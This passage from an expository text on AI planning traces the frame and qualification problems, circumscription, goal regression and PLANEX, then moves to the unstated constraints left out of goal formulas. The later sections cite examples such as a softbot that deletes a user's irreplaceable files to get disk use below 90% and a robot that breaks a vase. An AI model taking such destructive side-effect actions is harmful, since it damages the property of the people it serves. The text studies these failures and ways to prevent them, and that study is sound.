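Vladimir Lifschitz found conditions that rule this out, in a paper that Fikes and Nilsson credited with providing a satisfactory semantics. The list of facts may include simple ones such as on(C, A), which an action can delete one at a time. More complicated sentences may appear only if they are true in every state, so "no block is on itself" is allowed but "no block is on B" is not. Each action's description must also be accurate, which means, among other things, that any simple fact it doesn't delete must stay true after the action. Lifschitz proved that under these conditions, the list STRIPS computes for the end of a plan is true of the state the plan leads to. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a computer-checked version of the theorem.

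The theorem made STRIPS respectable, but it left the responsibility for accuracy with whoever writes the delete lists.

### The Yale shooting problem

Other researchers wanted to state the STRIPS assumption in logic, as one general rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic can't express this rule because adding premises never removes a conclusion, and here a new exception has to remove one. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, McDermott and others developed nonmonotonic logics, which allow a program to draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it later. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes no more exceptions than the facts require.

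Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested default reasoning on a short story. A person is alive when someone else loads a gun, waits and then shoots them. The axioms are that loading makes the gun loaded, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and facts persist from one state to the next unless there is an exception. Waiting has no listed effects. The obvious conclusion is that the person dies.

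| Outcome | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | the gun becomes unloaded during the wait |

In the second outcome, the gun becomes unloaded for no apparent reason, and the person survives. This outcome has one exception, as the intended one does, and removing it would bring back the fatal shot, which is also an exception. Under circumscription, a conclusion follows only if it is true in both outcomes, so all we can conclude about the end of the story is that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with Reiter's default logic, and also reported it for McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic.

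We get the intended outcome if we start at the beginning and assume at each step that things stay the same for as long as possible. We get the unintended one if we start at the end, assume that the person survives and work backward to what must have happened to the gun. The general rule didn't specify a direction in time. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring exceptions that come as late as possible, which gives the right answer here. Hanks and McDermott noted that this preference might not suit a richer story. If several years passed before the shot, we might reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

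Their deeper objection was that we had to know the right answer before we could choose the preference that produced it. The paper won a prize, and a longer version appeared as *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987). It drew so many replies that Baker and Ginsberg began *Temporal Projection and Explanation* by wondering what another could contribute. Their own reply was based on the idea that whether a situation counts as abnormal shouldn't depend on how it came about.

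The result weakened the hope that planners could replace all the frame axioms with one rule about persistence that used no knowledge of the domain. Hanks and McDermott expected other kinds of default reasoning to need other criteria.

### Successor state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, returned to classical logic with what the subtitle called "a simple solution (sometimes)". Frame axioms state what each action leaves unchanged, whereas a successor state axiom covers every action at once for a single kind of fact. The fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

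For the blocks world, let do(a, s) be the state after action a in state s, and let move(x, y, z) be the action of moving x from y to z, where y and z can be blocks or the table. For any action that is possible in s:

on(x, z, do(a, s)) ≡ ∃y [a = move(x, y, z)] ∨ (on(x, z, s) ∧ ¬∃w [a = move(x, z, w)])

Suppose C is on A, and the action moves B from the table onto C. The formula implies that C is still on A. Its first half is false because the action doesn't move C onto A, but its second half is true because C was already on A and the action doesn't move it off. The proof needs no frame axiom about B. Besides the formula, it needs only the assumption that actions with different names or arguments are different actions.

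In the robot domain above, four successor state axioms replace the 13 effect and frame axioms. The model also needs one axiom per action to state that action's requirements, so the total grows roughly with m + n, whereas the number of frame axioms grew with mn.

The axiom also supports goal regression, which Waldinger used in 1977. To check whether a fact holds after a plan, we replace it with the right-hand side of the axiom, which concerns the state one move earlier, and repeat this until we reach the initial facts. Reiter proved that the method is complete for theories of this kind. *Regression in Modal Logic*, by Demolombe, Herzig and Varzinczak, later extended both the solution to the frame problem and the regression method to modal logic. A proof by regression deals only with facts that bear on the question, but it may still have to trace a fact back through many steps that didn't affect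 it.

The same approach resolves the shooting story. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it or if it was already loaded, since no action in the story unloads it. Waiting therefore leaves the gun loaded, and the shot kills the person. This answer depends on treating the effect axioms as a complete list of causes, which is a stronger assumption than that exceptions are rare.

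### What the solution assumes

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan judged that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". The case for this is good. A full solution has to cope with simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, and Shanahan reported that several methods now do this well enough for AI based on logic. (Shanahan did not extend this verdict to the philosophers' broader question of how a mind picks out what is relevant.)

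Brachman and Levesque (2005) listed hidden events, simultaneous actions and how long actions take among the things Reiter's simple version leaves out. Its completeness assumption is also only as good as the knowledge of whoever writes the axioms. Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990) also stayed within ordinary logic and preserved the efficiency of STRIPS, but Schubert named the lack of any uniform way to decide what can affect what as a possible ultimate limit. Green's own frame axiom is a small example of this difficulty. It implies that a push moves only the object pushed, but Green pointed out that one box can knock into another. Green accepted the inaccuracy because the robot could look again after each push, and because simpler axioms can lead to shorter proofs.

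The idea that actions leave most things unchanged also depends on a sensible choice of vocabulary. Shanahan discussed an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined every particle in the universe as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Switching off the fridge then changes an astronomical number of facts, although the logic can handle this easily with a successor state axiom.

This matters when a new goal introduces a new term, such as the color of a box. Green's system then needs a frame axiom for every action that leaves color alone. Reiter's needs one successor state axiom, and STRIPS needs entries only in the actions that change color, if there are any. Both later methods save a great deal of writing and proof. But in all three cases, someone has to check every action to see whether it can change a box's color, because neither the goal nor the search procedure supplies that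 information.

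## The qualification problem and deciding what matters to a goal

A planner with a complete account of what actions change still needs to know when they work. In the blocks world, the entry for moving a block requires only that both blocks be clear, but a real block might also be too heavy or glued down. Conditions like these, which would stop an action from having its usual effect, are called qualifications, and the qualification problem is that nobody can list them all.

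In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken, and compatible with each other, and the boat must not leak. However many conditions we add, someone can think of another. A rule that leaves some out is false, because some boats will meet all the listed conditions and still not get across. Adding more conditions eventually makes the rule almost impossible to use, because a planner has to prove every one before it can conclude anything about the boat.

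Frame axioms were tedious to write, but with n actions and m kinds of fact we could count them. Qualifications have no fixed limit, since each one may involve something the action model doesn't represent. McCarthy imagined giving the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle to an uncooperative solver, who suggests walking upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If we exclude bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. If we give up and explain the intended solution, the solver objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

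Planning researchers usually avoid such arguments by choosing a representation that cannot express them. Saul Amarel's version of the puzzle describes each situation with three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000 after eleven crossings, and the digits cannot represent a leak or a bridge. But a person had to work out that only those three numbers mattered. McCarthy wanted a program to work this out from the text of the puzzle and common knowledge, and he thought it would be cheating to add a sentence saying that nothing could go wrong with the boat.

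### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy's proposal was circumscription, the form of default reasoning that assumes no more exceptions than the facts require. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), McCarthy wrote most of the exceptions with a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". A rule for boats in this style is:

boat(b) ∧ ¬ab(b) → usable(b)

In words, a boat is usable unless something is abnormal about it. We then add the exceptions we know about:

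- leaks(b) → ab(b)
- lacks_oars(b) → ab(b)

So far, other boats could be abnormal for other reasons. Circumscription closes the list. The program looks for a description that satisfies the exception rules when it replaces ab, and that covers only things that are abnormal. It may then conclude that the description covers everything abnormal. "Leaks or lacks oars" passes both tests, so the program concludes:

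ab(b) ≡ leaks(b) ∨ lacks_oars(b)

To show that a particular boat is usable, the program now has to establish only that the boat doesn't leak and has its oars. Its facts may already include this, or it may make the further conjecture that any leak would be among those facts. Every object is abnormal in some way, but a boat painted an odd color still floats, so McCarthy made the abnormality predicate, ab, apply to one aspect of a boat at a time.

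If we later learn about sea monsters, we can add a rule that a boat near one is abnormal, without changing the existing rule for boats. The program then won't conclude that a boat is usable until it can also rule out a monster. Adding exceptions this way makes the action model much easier to correct.

Circumscription weakens the proof that a plan will achieve its goal. When Green's theorem prover proved that a plan would work, the plan could fail only if an axiom was false. With circumscription, the boat can sink even if every axiom is true, because the proof also depends on the assumption that the program has taken every relevant exception into account. McCarthy accepted that this makes the conclusion a conjecture. Someone solving a puzzle can assume by convention that nothing else will come up, but someone who met these six people on a real river bank should treat that assumption as a hypothesis.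 A program could carry out its plan at once, or first look for facts that might change it.

McCarthy argued against treating bridges and sea monsters as merely improbable, because nobody could assign a probability to the whole situation and because we settle on the normal reading before such possibilities occur to us. He seems right about where people start, but his argument doesn't rule out using probabilities once someone has raised the possibility of a leak. In 1984 he conceded that circumscription cannot weigh evidence and suits snap decisions.

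Circumscription also weakened the separation between representing the world and searching for a plan. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) had defended studying representation separately, partly because one solution could then support many methods of search. But a program that uses circumscription has to choose which facts to take into account. Its conclusion can be false if it leaves out a relevant fact, though including irrelevant ones does no harm. In 1980, McCarthy wrote that the program would need domain-specific heuristics to decide which circumscriptions to make and when to withdraw them.

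In an example from the 1984 paper, the wrong choices lead the program to conclude that there are no birds. The axioms make birds abnormal because most objects can't fly. The program reaches its conclusion if it may adjust which things count as birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries while it minimizes abnormality. McCarthy suggested recording the right choices in a separate "policy" database, though he called this idea somewhat unsatisfactory. Like search control knowledge, the policy is neither a goal nor a description of actions, but a bad policy leads the program to false conclusions, whereas bad search control knowledge usually just wastes time.

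Language models are a newer source of preconditions, although they can't supply every qualification. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a problem on which a standard search method examined 275,000 nodes and took 50 to 55 seconds to find a seven-step plan. Classical planners became fast when they received a small set of preconditions from a language model. Extra preconditions therefore guide the search as well as describing the actions, and a mistaken one could rule out a plan that would have worked.

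### Checking only what the plan needs

The engineers at the Stanford Research Institute had to deal with qualifications before McCarthy published a logic for them. Their robot, Shakey, often ended up in a different state from the one STRIPS had predicted. Fikes and Nilsson recalled that the two states rarely matched exactly and didn't need to, because most facts about a situation don't affect whether a plan succeeds. The engineers had to identify the few facts that do.

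*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's actions. For each point in a plan, PLANEX uses a kernel, a set of facts that are enough for the remaining steps to work. Goal regression can find these kernels by working back through the plan from the goal.

In their example, the robot is in room 1 and a box is in room 2. Door 1 joins rooms 1 and 2, and door 2 joins rooms 2 and 3. The goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS produces a two-step plan: go through door 1 to room 2, then push the box through door 1 to room 1.

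1. At the end, the box must be in room 1.
2. Pushing the box makes this true, so it needn't be true before the push. The push has its own requirements, though: the robot and the box must both be in room 2, and door 1 must join the two rooms.
3. Going to room 2 puts the robot there, so that requirement drops out as well. The requirements about the box and the door remain, and going through the door adds the requirement that the robot start in room 1.

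Suppose the user changes the goal to having the robot in room 3. The new plan is to go through door 1 and then door 2. The initial facts and the action model stay the same, but the kernels change.

| Point in the plan | Kernel for "a box in room 1" | Kernel for "robot in room 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | robot in room 1; box in room 2; door 1 joins rooms 1 and 2 | robot in room 1; door 1 joins rooms 1 and 2; door 2 joins rooms 2 and 3 |
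| Before step 2 | robot in room 2; box in room 2; door 1 joins rooms 1 and 2 | robot in room 2; door 2 joins rooms 2 and 3 |
| At the end | box in room 1 | robot in room 3 |

Door 2 is irrelevant to the original goal, and the box is irrelevant to the new one. The system can store facts about both without reference to any goal, but the goal determines which are worth checking. The program derives this from the goal, the plan and the action model, so nobody has to specify it by hand.

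PLANEX checks the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and resumes the plan from the latest point whose kernel is true. If someone else moves the box to room 1 while the robot is on its way, PLANEX stops. If a push fails and leaves the robot and the box in room 2, it repeats the push. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan. Checking in reverse also lets PLANEX skip pointless detours, such as climbing onto a box and straight off again, because the kernel for the point after the detour is already true before the detour starts.

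PLANEX can recover from more surprises than the table suggests because it uses a generalized plan, with variables in place of most of the particular rooms and doors. If the robot strays into room 3, it can go through door 2 to room 2 and continue without replanning. Before execution, PLANEX fills in only the details that the proof of the goal depends on, which here are room 1 and the particular box. Any box would satisfy the goal, but the proof used this one, so if someone put a different box in room 1, the robot would still go and fetch the original. Fikes and colleagues knew of a more general method but decided against the added complication.

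Execution monitoring handles many unlisted qualifications by detecting that an action has failed, so nobody has to predict the cause. This works well when failure does little harm and the action can be retried, as when a robot pushes a box, but less well when a boat sinks in midstream. The kernels also contain only conditions from the action model. If someone has nailed the box to the floor, the kernel for pushing it stays true after each attempt, and nothing in the basic procedure stops the robot from pushing forever. The monitor also assumes that the robot's sensor reports are correct, so it cannot detect a false report or request another reading.

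### The philosophers' frame problem

Shakey's world contained a few rooms and boxes. Philosophers asked how a robot that knew as much as a person could pick out the relevant knowledge in time, and they also called this the frame problem. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't realize that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and its bomb explodes while it is still listing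 the irrelevant ones.

Dennett linked this to the qualification problem, since people somehow ignore what they should ignore while staying alert to what matters. Patrick Hayes, who had introduced the term "frame problem" with McCarthy, called the broader issue "the whole pudding". Some philosophers thought it was really the problem of induction, of how past experience justifies beliefs about the future. Dennett disagreed, and imagined giving the second robot perfect knowledge. The robot assigns a probability of 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon and 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room. Its beliefs are as accurate as they could be, but it still has to find the one about the bomb before time runs out.

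Goal regression would have saved R1. Suppose the goal is to have the battery outside and the bomb not outside. In the action model, pulling a wagon moves everything on it, so regressing the second half of the goal through the pull gives the requirement that the bomb is not on the wagon. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon, so it rejects the plan without considering the walls or the elephants. The second robot got lost because it reasoned forward from the action and had no way to tell which consequences it needed. But regression helps only if the goal includes the condition about the bomb and the action model covers things on wagons. Dennett could also reply that a robot with trillions of facts would still need a fast way to find the rule about wagons.

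Jerry Fodor argued that no such method could work in general, because anything we know might turn out to be relevant to anything else. He compared the difficulty to that of Hamlet, who doesn't know when to stop thinking, as Shanahan's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Hubert Dreyfus added a regress argument. If a program uses the context to decide which facts are relevant, it must first recognize the context. To do that, it needs to know which features of the situation are relevant, and this depends on a broader context.

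Drew McDermott replied that most programs already had a workable method, which he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. As in STRIPS, the program updates a fact only if it has evidence that an action changed it. A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard would update the cup's position, but wouldn't check whether the cup held a spoon unless its goal involved one. McDermott also pointed out that people often miss consequences they could have worked out. Fodor answered that human fallibility doesn't explain how to decide what to consider and what to ignore. This is a fair answer if we want a theory of human thought, but someone building a robot can start with an imperfect rule for what to consider and improve it when the robot makes mistakes.

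In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow, technical issue, and agreed with McDermott that nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved it. The Yale shooting problem cast doubt on this a year later. McCarthy also objected to Dennett's image of a walking encyclopedia that falls off a cliff despite knowing all about cliffs, because an encyclopedia does nothing without a mechanism that uses its facts. The mechanism he preferred was a program that reasons from sentences, including sentences that state its goals, to a conclusion about what to do.

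McCarthy admitted that no such program existed. Planners like STRIPS worked because people had debugged the particular collections of facts the planners used. This is a more serious problem for replaceable goals than Fodor's argument, because an unusual goal may need new facts, and adding facts can make such a planner draw false conclusions even when the facts are true.

### Does relevance tie knowledge to goals?

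Shanahan used the teacup to show that relevance depends on the task. If a robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Both consequences follow from the same facts and the same action model, and the goal determines only which of them the robot needs to work out. The example shows that using knowledge requires a goal, but not that a system must store its knowledge with a particular goal in mind. PLANEX is a small example of a system that stored its knowledge without one.

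Fodor's argument doesn't close this gap either. If anything might be relevant, a robot needs access to everything it knows, whatever its goal. Shanahan noted that a search engine already has this kind of access and can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. The hard part is realizing that bananas and mandolins bear on the problem. That may require a lot of knowledge about what tends to matter for which purposes, but a system could hold such knowledge for many purposes at once.

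Dreyfus's own alternative would tie the two together much more closely. He favored the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience shapes a repertoire of stable patterns of activity, and a new situation triggers one of them. What the situation means to the animal is part of its response. Such a system has no neutral store of facts that could be used for a new goal, so changing what matters to it would mean retraining it. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, argued that the frame problem is no reason to abandon representations for designs like this. Shanahan's proposal with the psychologist Bernard Baars was also inspired by the brain, but it uses many specialist processes that assess in parallel whether they have something relevant to contribute, and a shared workspace that combines the results.

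Designers of symbolic programs could also tie knowledge to purposes to make the programs faster. In the 1970s, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank proposed storing knowledge as stereotypes of familiar situations, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. A stereotype specifies what the program should attend to and what it can assume, so the program doesn't have to work out relevance each time. Dennett described this as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems an agent is likely to meet, and observed that such programs recover badly when a situation departs from the stereotype. A new goal can cause the same trouble in a familiar situation. A script for making tea doesn't need to include the shelf under the cup, so it is of little use to a robot whose owner now wants the cupboard cleaned.

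## What a goal formula leaves out

Goal regression would have saved Dennett's robot only if someone had written into the goal that the bomb must not come out with the battery. People rarely write such conditions down because they take them for granted. A goal formula lists only the facts that must hold when the plan ends, so any plan that achieves them counts as a solution, whatever else it changes.

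*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples of agents causing harm while pursuing a stated goal. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A user asks a softbot (a software robot) to get disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files.

The second example is easy to turn into a planning problem. Suppose the disk is 94% full, and a manuscript called paper.tex takes up 5%. There are two actions:

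- Delete file f. This requires f to be on the disk, removes it and frees its space.
- Copy file f to tape. This requires f to be on the disk and makes it true that f is on tape.

The one-step plan of deleting paper.tex reduces disk use to 89%. The action's requirements hold, the action model predicts its effects accurately, and the goal is true at the end. A planner that tries shorter plans first will find this plan before the one that copies the manuscript to tape and then deletes it.

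### Finding out a fact and making it true

Softbots often start out knowing little about a computer's files, so users give them goals of finding information. Suppose a user wants to know which file is named paper.tex. If the goal formula is "some file is named paper.tex", a planner can satisfy it by renaming any file to paper.tex.

Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992), in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*, dealt with this by labeling the conditions in a goal. The agent may use any available means to make a "satisfy" condition true. It must learn whether a "find-out" condition holds, and it must not change the fact described by a "hands-off" condition. *Leap Before You Look*, which describes a later planner called PUCCINI, treats hands-off as a maintenance goal, which applies throughout the plan.

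PUCCINI could also accept the goal of finding the file currently named paper.tex and renaming it kr.tex. Most planners could not express this goal. A successful plan changes the name that identified the file, so the goal has to include conditions on both the starting state and the final state.

### Checking a plan for harm

Weld and Etzioni wanted a more general way to protect things. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being, even when ordered to. They took a modest part of this idea and defined a constraint called dont-disturb. If W₀ describes the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's jth action, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when, for every j and every way θ of filling in C's variables:

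if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

In words, whatever instances of C are true at the start must stay true after every action. The rule for backups is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

If something is a file or has a copy on tape at the start, at least one of those must remain true. The agent only has to avoid creating new violations. If a rule forbids making a user's private files readable and one is already readable, the agent can leave it that way. No set of these rules can be contradictory, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Together, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) have the same effect as a hands-off condition on P.

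The planner checks the rules each time it considers adding an action. It compares each of the action's effects with each rule and works out when the effect would break it. Deleting paper.tex would break the backup rule if there were no copy on tape. Weld and Etzioni allowed the planner four responses:

1. Disavow the effect, if it was already true at the start. This doesn't work here because paper.tex exists.
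2. Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making that condition false. Deletion has no such condition. Dennett's robot could have used this response, though, because pulling the wagon moves the bomb only if the bomb is on it.
3. Evade it, by making the rule hold in some other way. The planner regresses "paper.tex is on tape" through the deletion and gets a new subgoal, which is to copy the file to tape first.
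4. Refuse to add the action, and look for another way to reach the goal.

The softbot therefore copies the manuscript before deleting it. If the tape drive is broken and nothing else can safely be deleted, the softbot finds no plan. Weld and Etzioni intended this, because they gave dont-disturb rules priority over the user's goal.

A single check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the rule. The consequences for the search are harder to predict. Refusing actions removes branches from the search tree, which may speed up the search, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. It develops ways to recognize states from which the planner can no longer avoid the forbidden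 condition. In a large experiment, these often did better than simply discarding states where the condition was already true. A rule like this belongs to the goal specification, but enforcing it efficiently took new search methods.

### Cleaning up afterward

A rule that applies at every step can be too strict. To look for a message in compressed mail files, a softbot has to uncompress them, which dont-disturb(compressed(f)) would forbid. Weld and Etzioni's weaker constraint, restore(compressed(f)), requires only that files compressed at the start are compressed again at the end.

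The planner first makes a plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then checks the plan's actions for effects that break a restore constraint and adds a cleanup goal for each one. For example, a plan to print a compressed file becomes uncompress, print, compress. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when someone wipes crumbs from a counter onto the floor, so the planner checks the cleanup actions too. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. This is more lenient than the formal definition of restore, which allows a mess only if the user's goal logically requires it.

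The method can fail when only one of two ways to achieve the goal leaves a permanent mess, because the planner may already have chosen that way. Reconsidering the choice could mean searching every possible plan. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attributed to most actions in kitchens and operating systems being reversible. They also conjectured that cleanup goals rarely interfere with each other. If so, the planner can achieve them one at a time in any order, which is a stronger property than Korf's serializability, which requires only one workable order.

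### One constraint among many

Thirty years earlier, Herbert Simon had argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that a course of action usually has to satisfy a set of constraints, and that the set, rather than any one of them, is the real goal. For example, someone might need a diet that is both nutritious and cheap. We could describe the goal as saving money, with nutrition as a constraint, or as eating well within a budget. Simon thought we single out one constraint as the goal either because it motivates the person deciding or because it guides the search for alternatives.

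In the disk example, the user is annoyed by a full disk, so getting below 90% becomes the goal. That goal also leads the planner to consider deleting files, while the backup rule at first only tests plans the planner has already generated. When the planner acts to avoid a violation, however, the backup rule creates a new subgoal and leads the planner to consider another action. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Edward Banfield made a similar distinction between the active end that prompts a plan and the contextual ends that also matter to the planner. His example was a man who burned down his house to get rid of the rats.

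Simon's account explains why people leave so much out of a goal, but a plain set of constraints doesn't determine which to give up when they conflict. Weld and Etzioni had to add a ranking that put dont-disturb rules above the user's goal and restore constraints below it.

### Goals as preferences, all else equal

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, asked what we can infer about someone's preferences from the fact that they have a goal. Having a goal doesn't mean preferring every outcome in which the goal is true to every outcome in which it is false. A hungry monkey wants bananas, but many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, because the monkey might get very few, wait a long time for them or slip on a peel.

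Their definition compares only outcomes that are otherwise the same. Let γ be the goal condition and β a description of everything else the agent cares about. Then γ is a goal if, for every β:

(γ, β) is at least as good as (¬γ, β)

The comparison applies only where both outcomes are possible. In the disk example, γ means disk use is below 90%, and β is whether the manuscript survives.

| First outcome | Second outcome | What follows from the goal |
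|---|---|---|
| below 90%, manuscript survives | above 90%, manuscript survives | first is at least as good |
| below 90%, manuscript lost | above 90%, manuscript lost | first is at least as good |
| below 90%, manuscript lost | above 90%, manuscript survives | nothing |
| below 90%, manuscript survives | below 90%, manuscript lost | nothing |

The third row compares the destructive plan with doing nothing, and the goal gives no reason to prefer either. The fourth row compares the safe plan with the destructive one. The goal doesn't rank these either, so it is compatible with a user who would prefer the manuscript destroyed. Wellman and Doyle concluded that goals are an inadequate basis for choosing actions unless people add more detailed preferences.

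The definition also casts doubt on the routine step of splitting a goal into parts. A user may want the manuscript on tape and off the disk, but not off the disk unless it is on tape. Getting it off the disk is then not a goal by itself, even though the combination is, so a planner that removes it from the disk and then can't put it on tape has made things worse.

What counts as a goal can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. In one of Wellman and Doyle's examples, a person prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and not to wear one out of the rain. Wearing a raincoat is therefore not a goal if the description lists "raincoat" and "in the rain" separately. But if the description lists "raincoat", "raincoat while out of the rain" and "no raincoat while out of the rain", the first item can change while the other two stay fixed only when the person is in the rain. All the remaining comparisons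 favor the raincoat, so wearing one becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggested looking for a more basic condition, such as being dry. A user who wants to replace a goal therefore has to consider whether the existing vocabulary suits the new one, because a formula may be legal in the input language and still misrepresent what the user prefers.

Despite these problems, Wellman and Doyle defended goals as an approximation to preferences that reduces the computation needed for planning. A goal fixes a few features of the outcome, which narrows the search and gives the planner an easy test for when to stop. With a full ranking of outcomes, the planner would have to look for the best plan, and Weld and Etzioni noted that in the worst case this means examining every plan. Goal formulas are short partly because short formulas help the search. This connects goals to search more fundamentally than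 anything in GPS or STRIPS, since it affects what people put in the goal before any planner runs.

### Counting side effects

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, returned to the problem with a different approach. They wanted a planner to limit its side effects even when the user hasn't listed what to protect. They defined several kinds:

- A fluent side effect is a change to a fact that the goal didn't ask for. (A fluent is a fact that can change.)
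- A goal side effect occurs when a plan makes it impossible for some agent to achieve a goal that it could have achieved before.
- A policy side effect occurs when an agent's existing way of achieving a goal no longer works, even if another way does.

In the paper's main example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory. It leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, which gives a goal side effect score of 3. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a better plan uses this to leave only one goal out of reach, for a score of 1. That plan's policy side effect score is 2, because it also counts the raccoon's original path to the fountain, which is blocked even though the raccoon can get there another way.

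To find such plans automatically, Klassen and colleagues translated the problem into an ordinary planning problem in which actions have costs, so that the plan with the lowest total cost is the one with the lowest score.

The disk example shows how much the choice between their definitions matters. Suppose someone may later want to print the manuscript and can copy files back from tape, but would normally print straight from the disk.

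| Plan | Fluent side effects | Goal side effects | Policy side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete paper.tex | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy paper.tex to tape, then delete it | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A planner that changes as few facts as possible deletes the only copy of a file, because making a backup counts as an extra change. Minimizing goal side effects gives the right plan, which is to make a backup before deleting. Minimizing policy side effects doesn't distinguish the two plans, since printing straight from the disk fails with or without a backup.

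### What stays the same and what ought to

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) drew many machine learning researchers' attention to side effects. Its best-known example is a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. In a footnote, the paper says the problem "seems related to the frame problem" and cites earlier work on knowledge representation. Later papers on side effects, such as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), also cite McCarthy and Hayes.

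In both the frame problem and the problem of side effects, people want to avoid writing a long list of things that an action leaves alone, and "everything else stays the same" looks like a good default. This default is a prediction about the world in the frame problem, but a guess about what people want when applied to side effects.

A planner can have a correct action model and an incomplete goal, or the reverse. In the disk example, the action model correctly implies that the manuscript will be gone and every other file will still be there, but the goal doesn't include keeping the manuscript, so the planner goes ahead. In the reverse case, box B2 sits on box B1, and the action model doesn't account for B2 moving along with B1. The user can write "B2 stays where it is" into the goal and still get a plan that moves it. Someone could correct that action model by watching the boxes, but watching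 them wouldn't show whether B2 ought to stay put.

A dont-disturb check can prevent a harmful side effect only if the action model includes it, because the check examines only an action's listed effects. Weld and Etzioni assumed that each action's description listed every change, including changes derivable from others. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) considered that level of completeness unattainable in complex real settings, whether the model is handwritten or learned.

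### Once for every goal, or once for every domain?

If a user had to write a new list of protections for each goal, replacing a goal would be much more work than it looks. Amodei and colleagues hoped this could be avoided, because side effects are often similar across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad for most of them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes small test environments for learning agents, also calls for a general heuristic against side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse.

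The simplest candidate is a rule to change as little as possible. Amodei and colleagues called a version of it very naive, since an agent that penalizes any difference from the starting state will also resist changes made by nature or other people. This matters less in classical planning, which assumes that nobody else is acting. But even there, although the rule is the same in every domain, its result depends on which facts someone chose to include in the action model. In the disk example, adding a fact about whether the text survives anywhere would turn the 1–2 count of fluent side effects into a tie, and a second fact of this kind would reverse the ranking.

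Minimizing goal side effects gives more sensible results, but someone has to list the goals that other agents might have and weight them by likelihood or importance. Klassen and colleagues allowed the list to contain every possible goal, but that still includes only goals the model's vocabulary can express. They suspected that planning researchers had overlooked side effects because people usually design symbolic domains by hand for specific tasks, often without symbols for anything else that might happen. A blocks-world planner can't plan to protect a vase if its model contains only blocks. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) expected that learned models could lead people to write incomplete goals more often. They also thought that a more detailed model might let a planner detect side effects its users hadn't considered.

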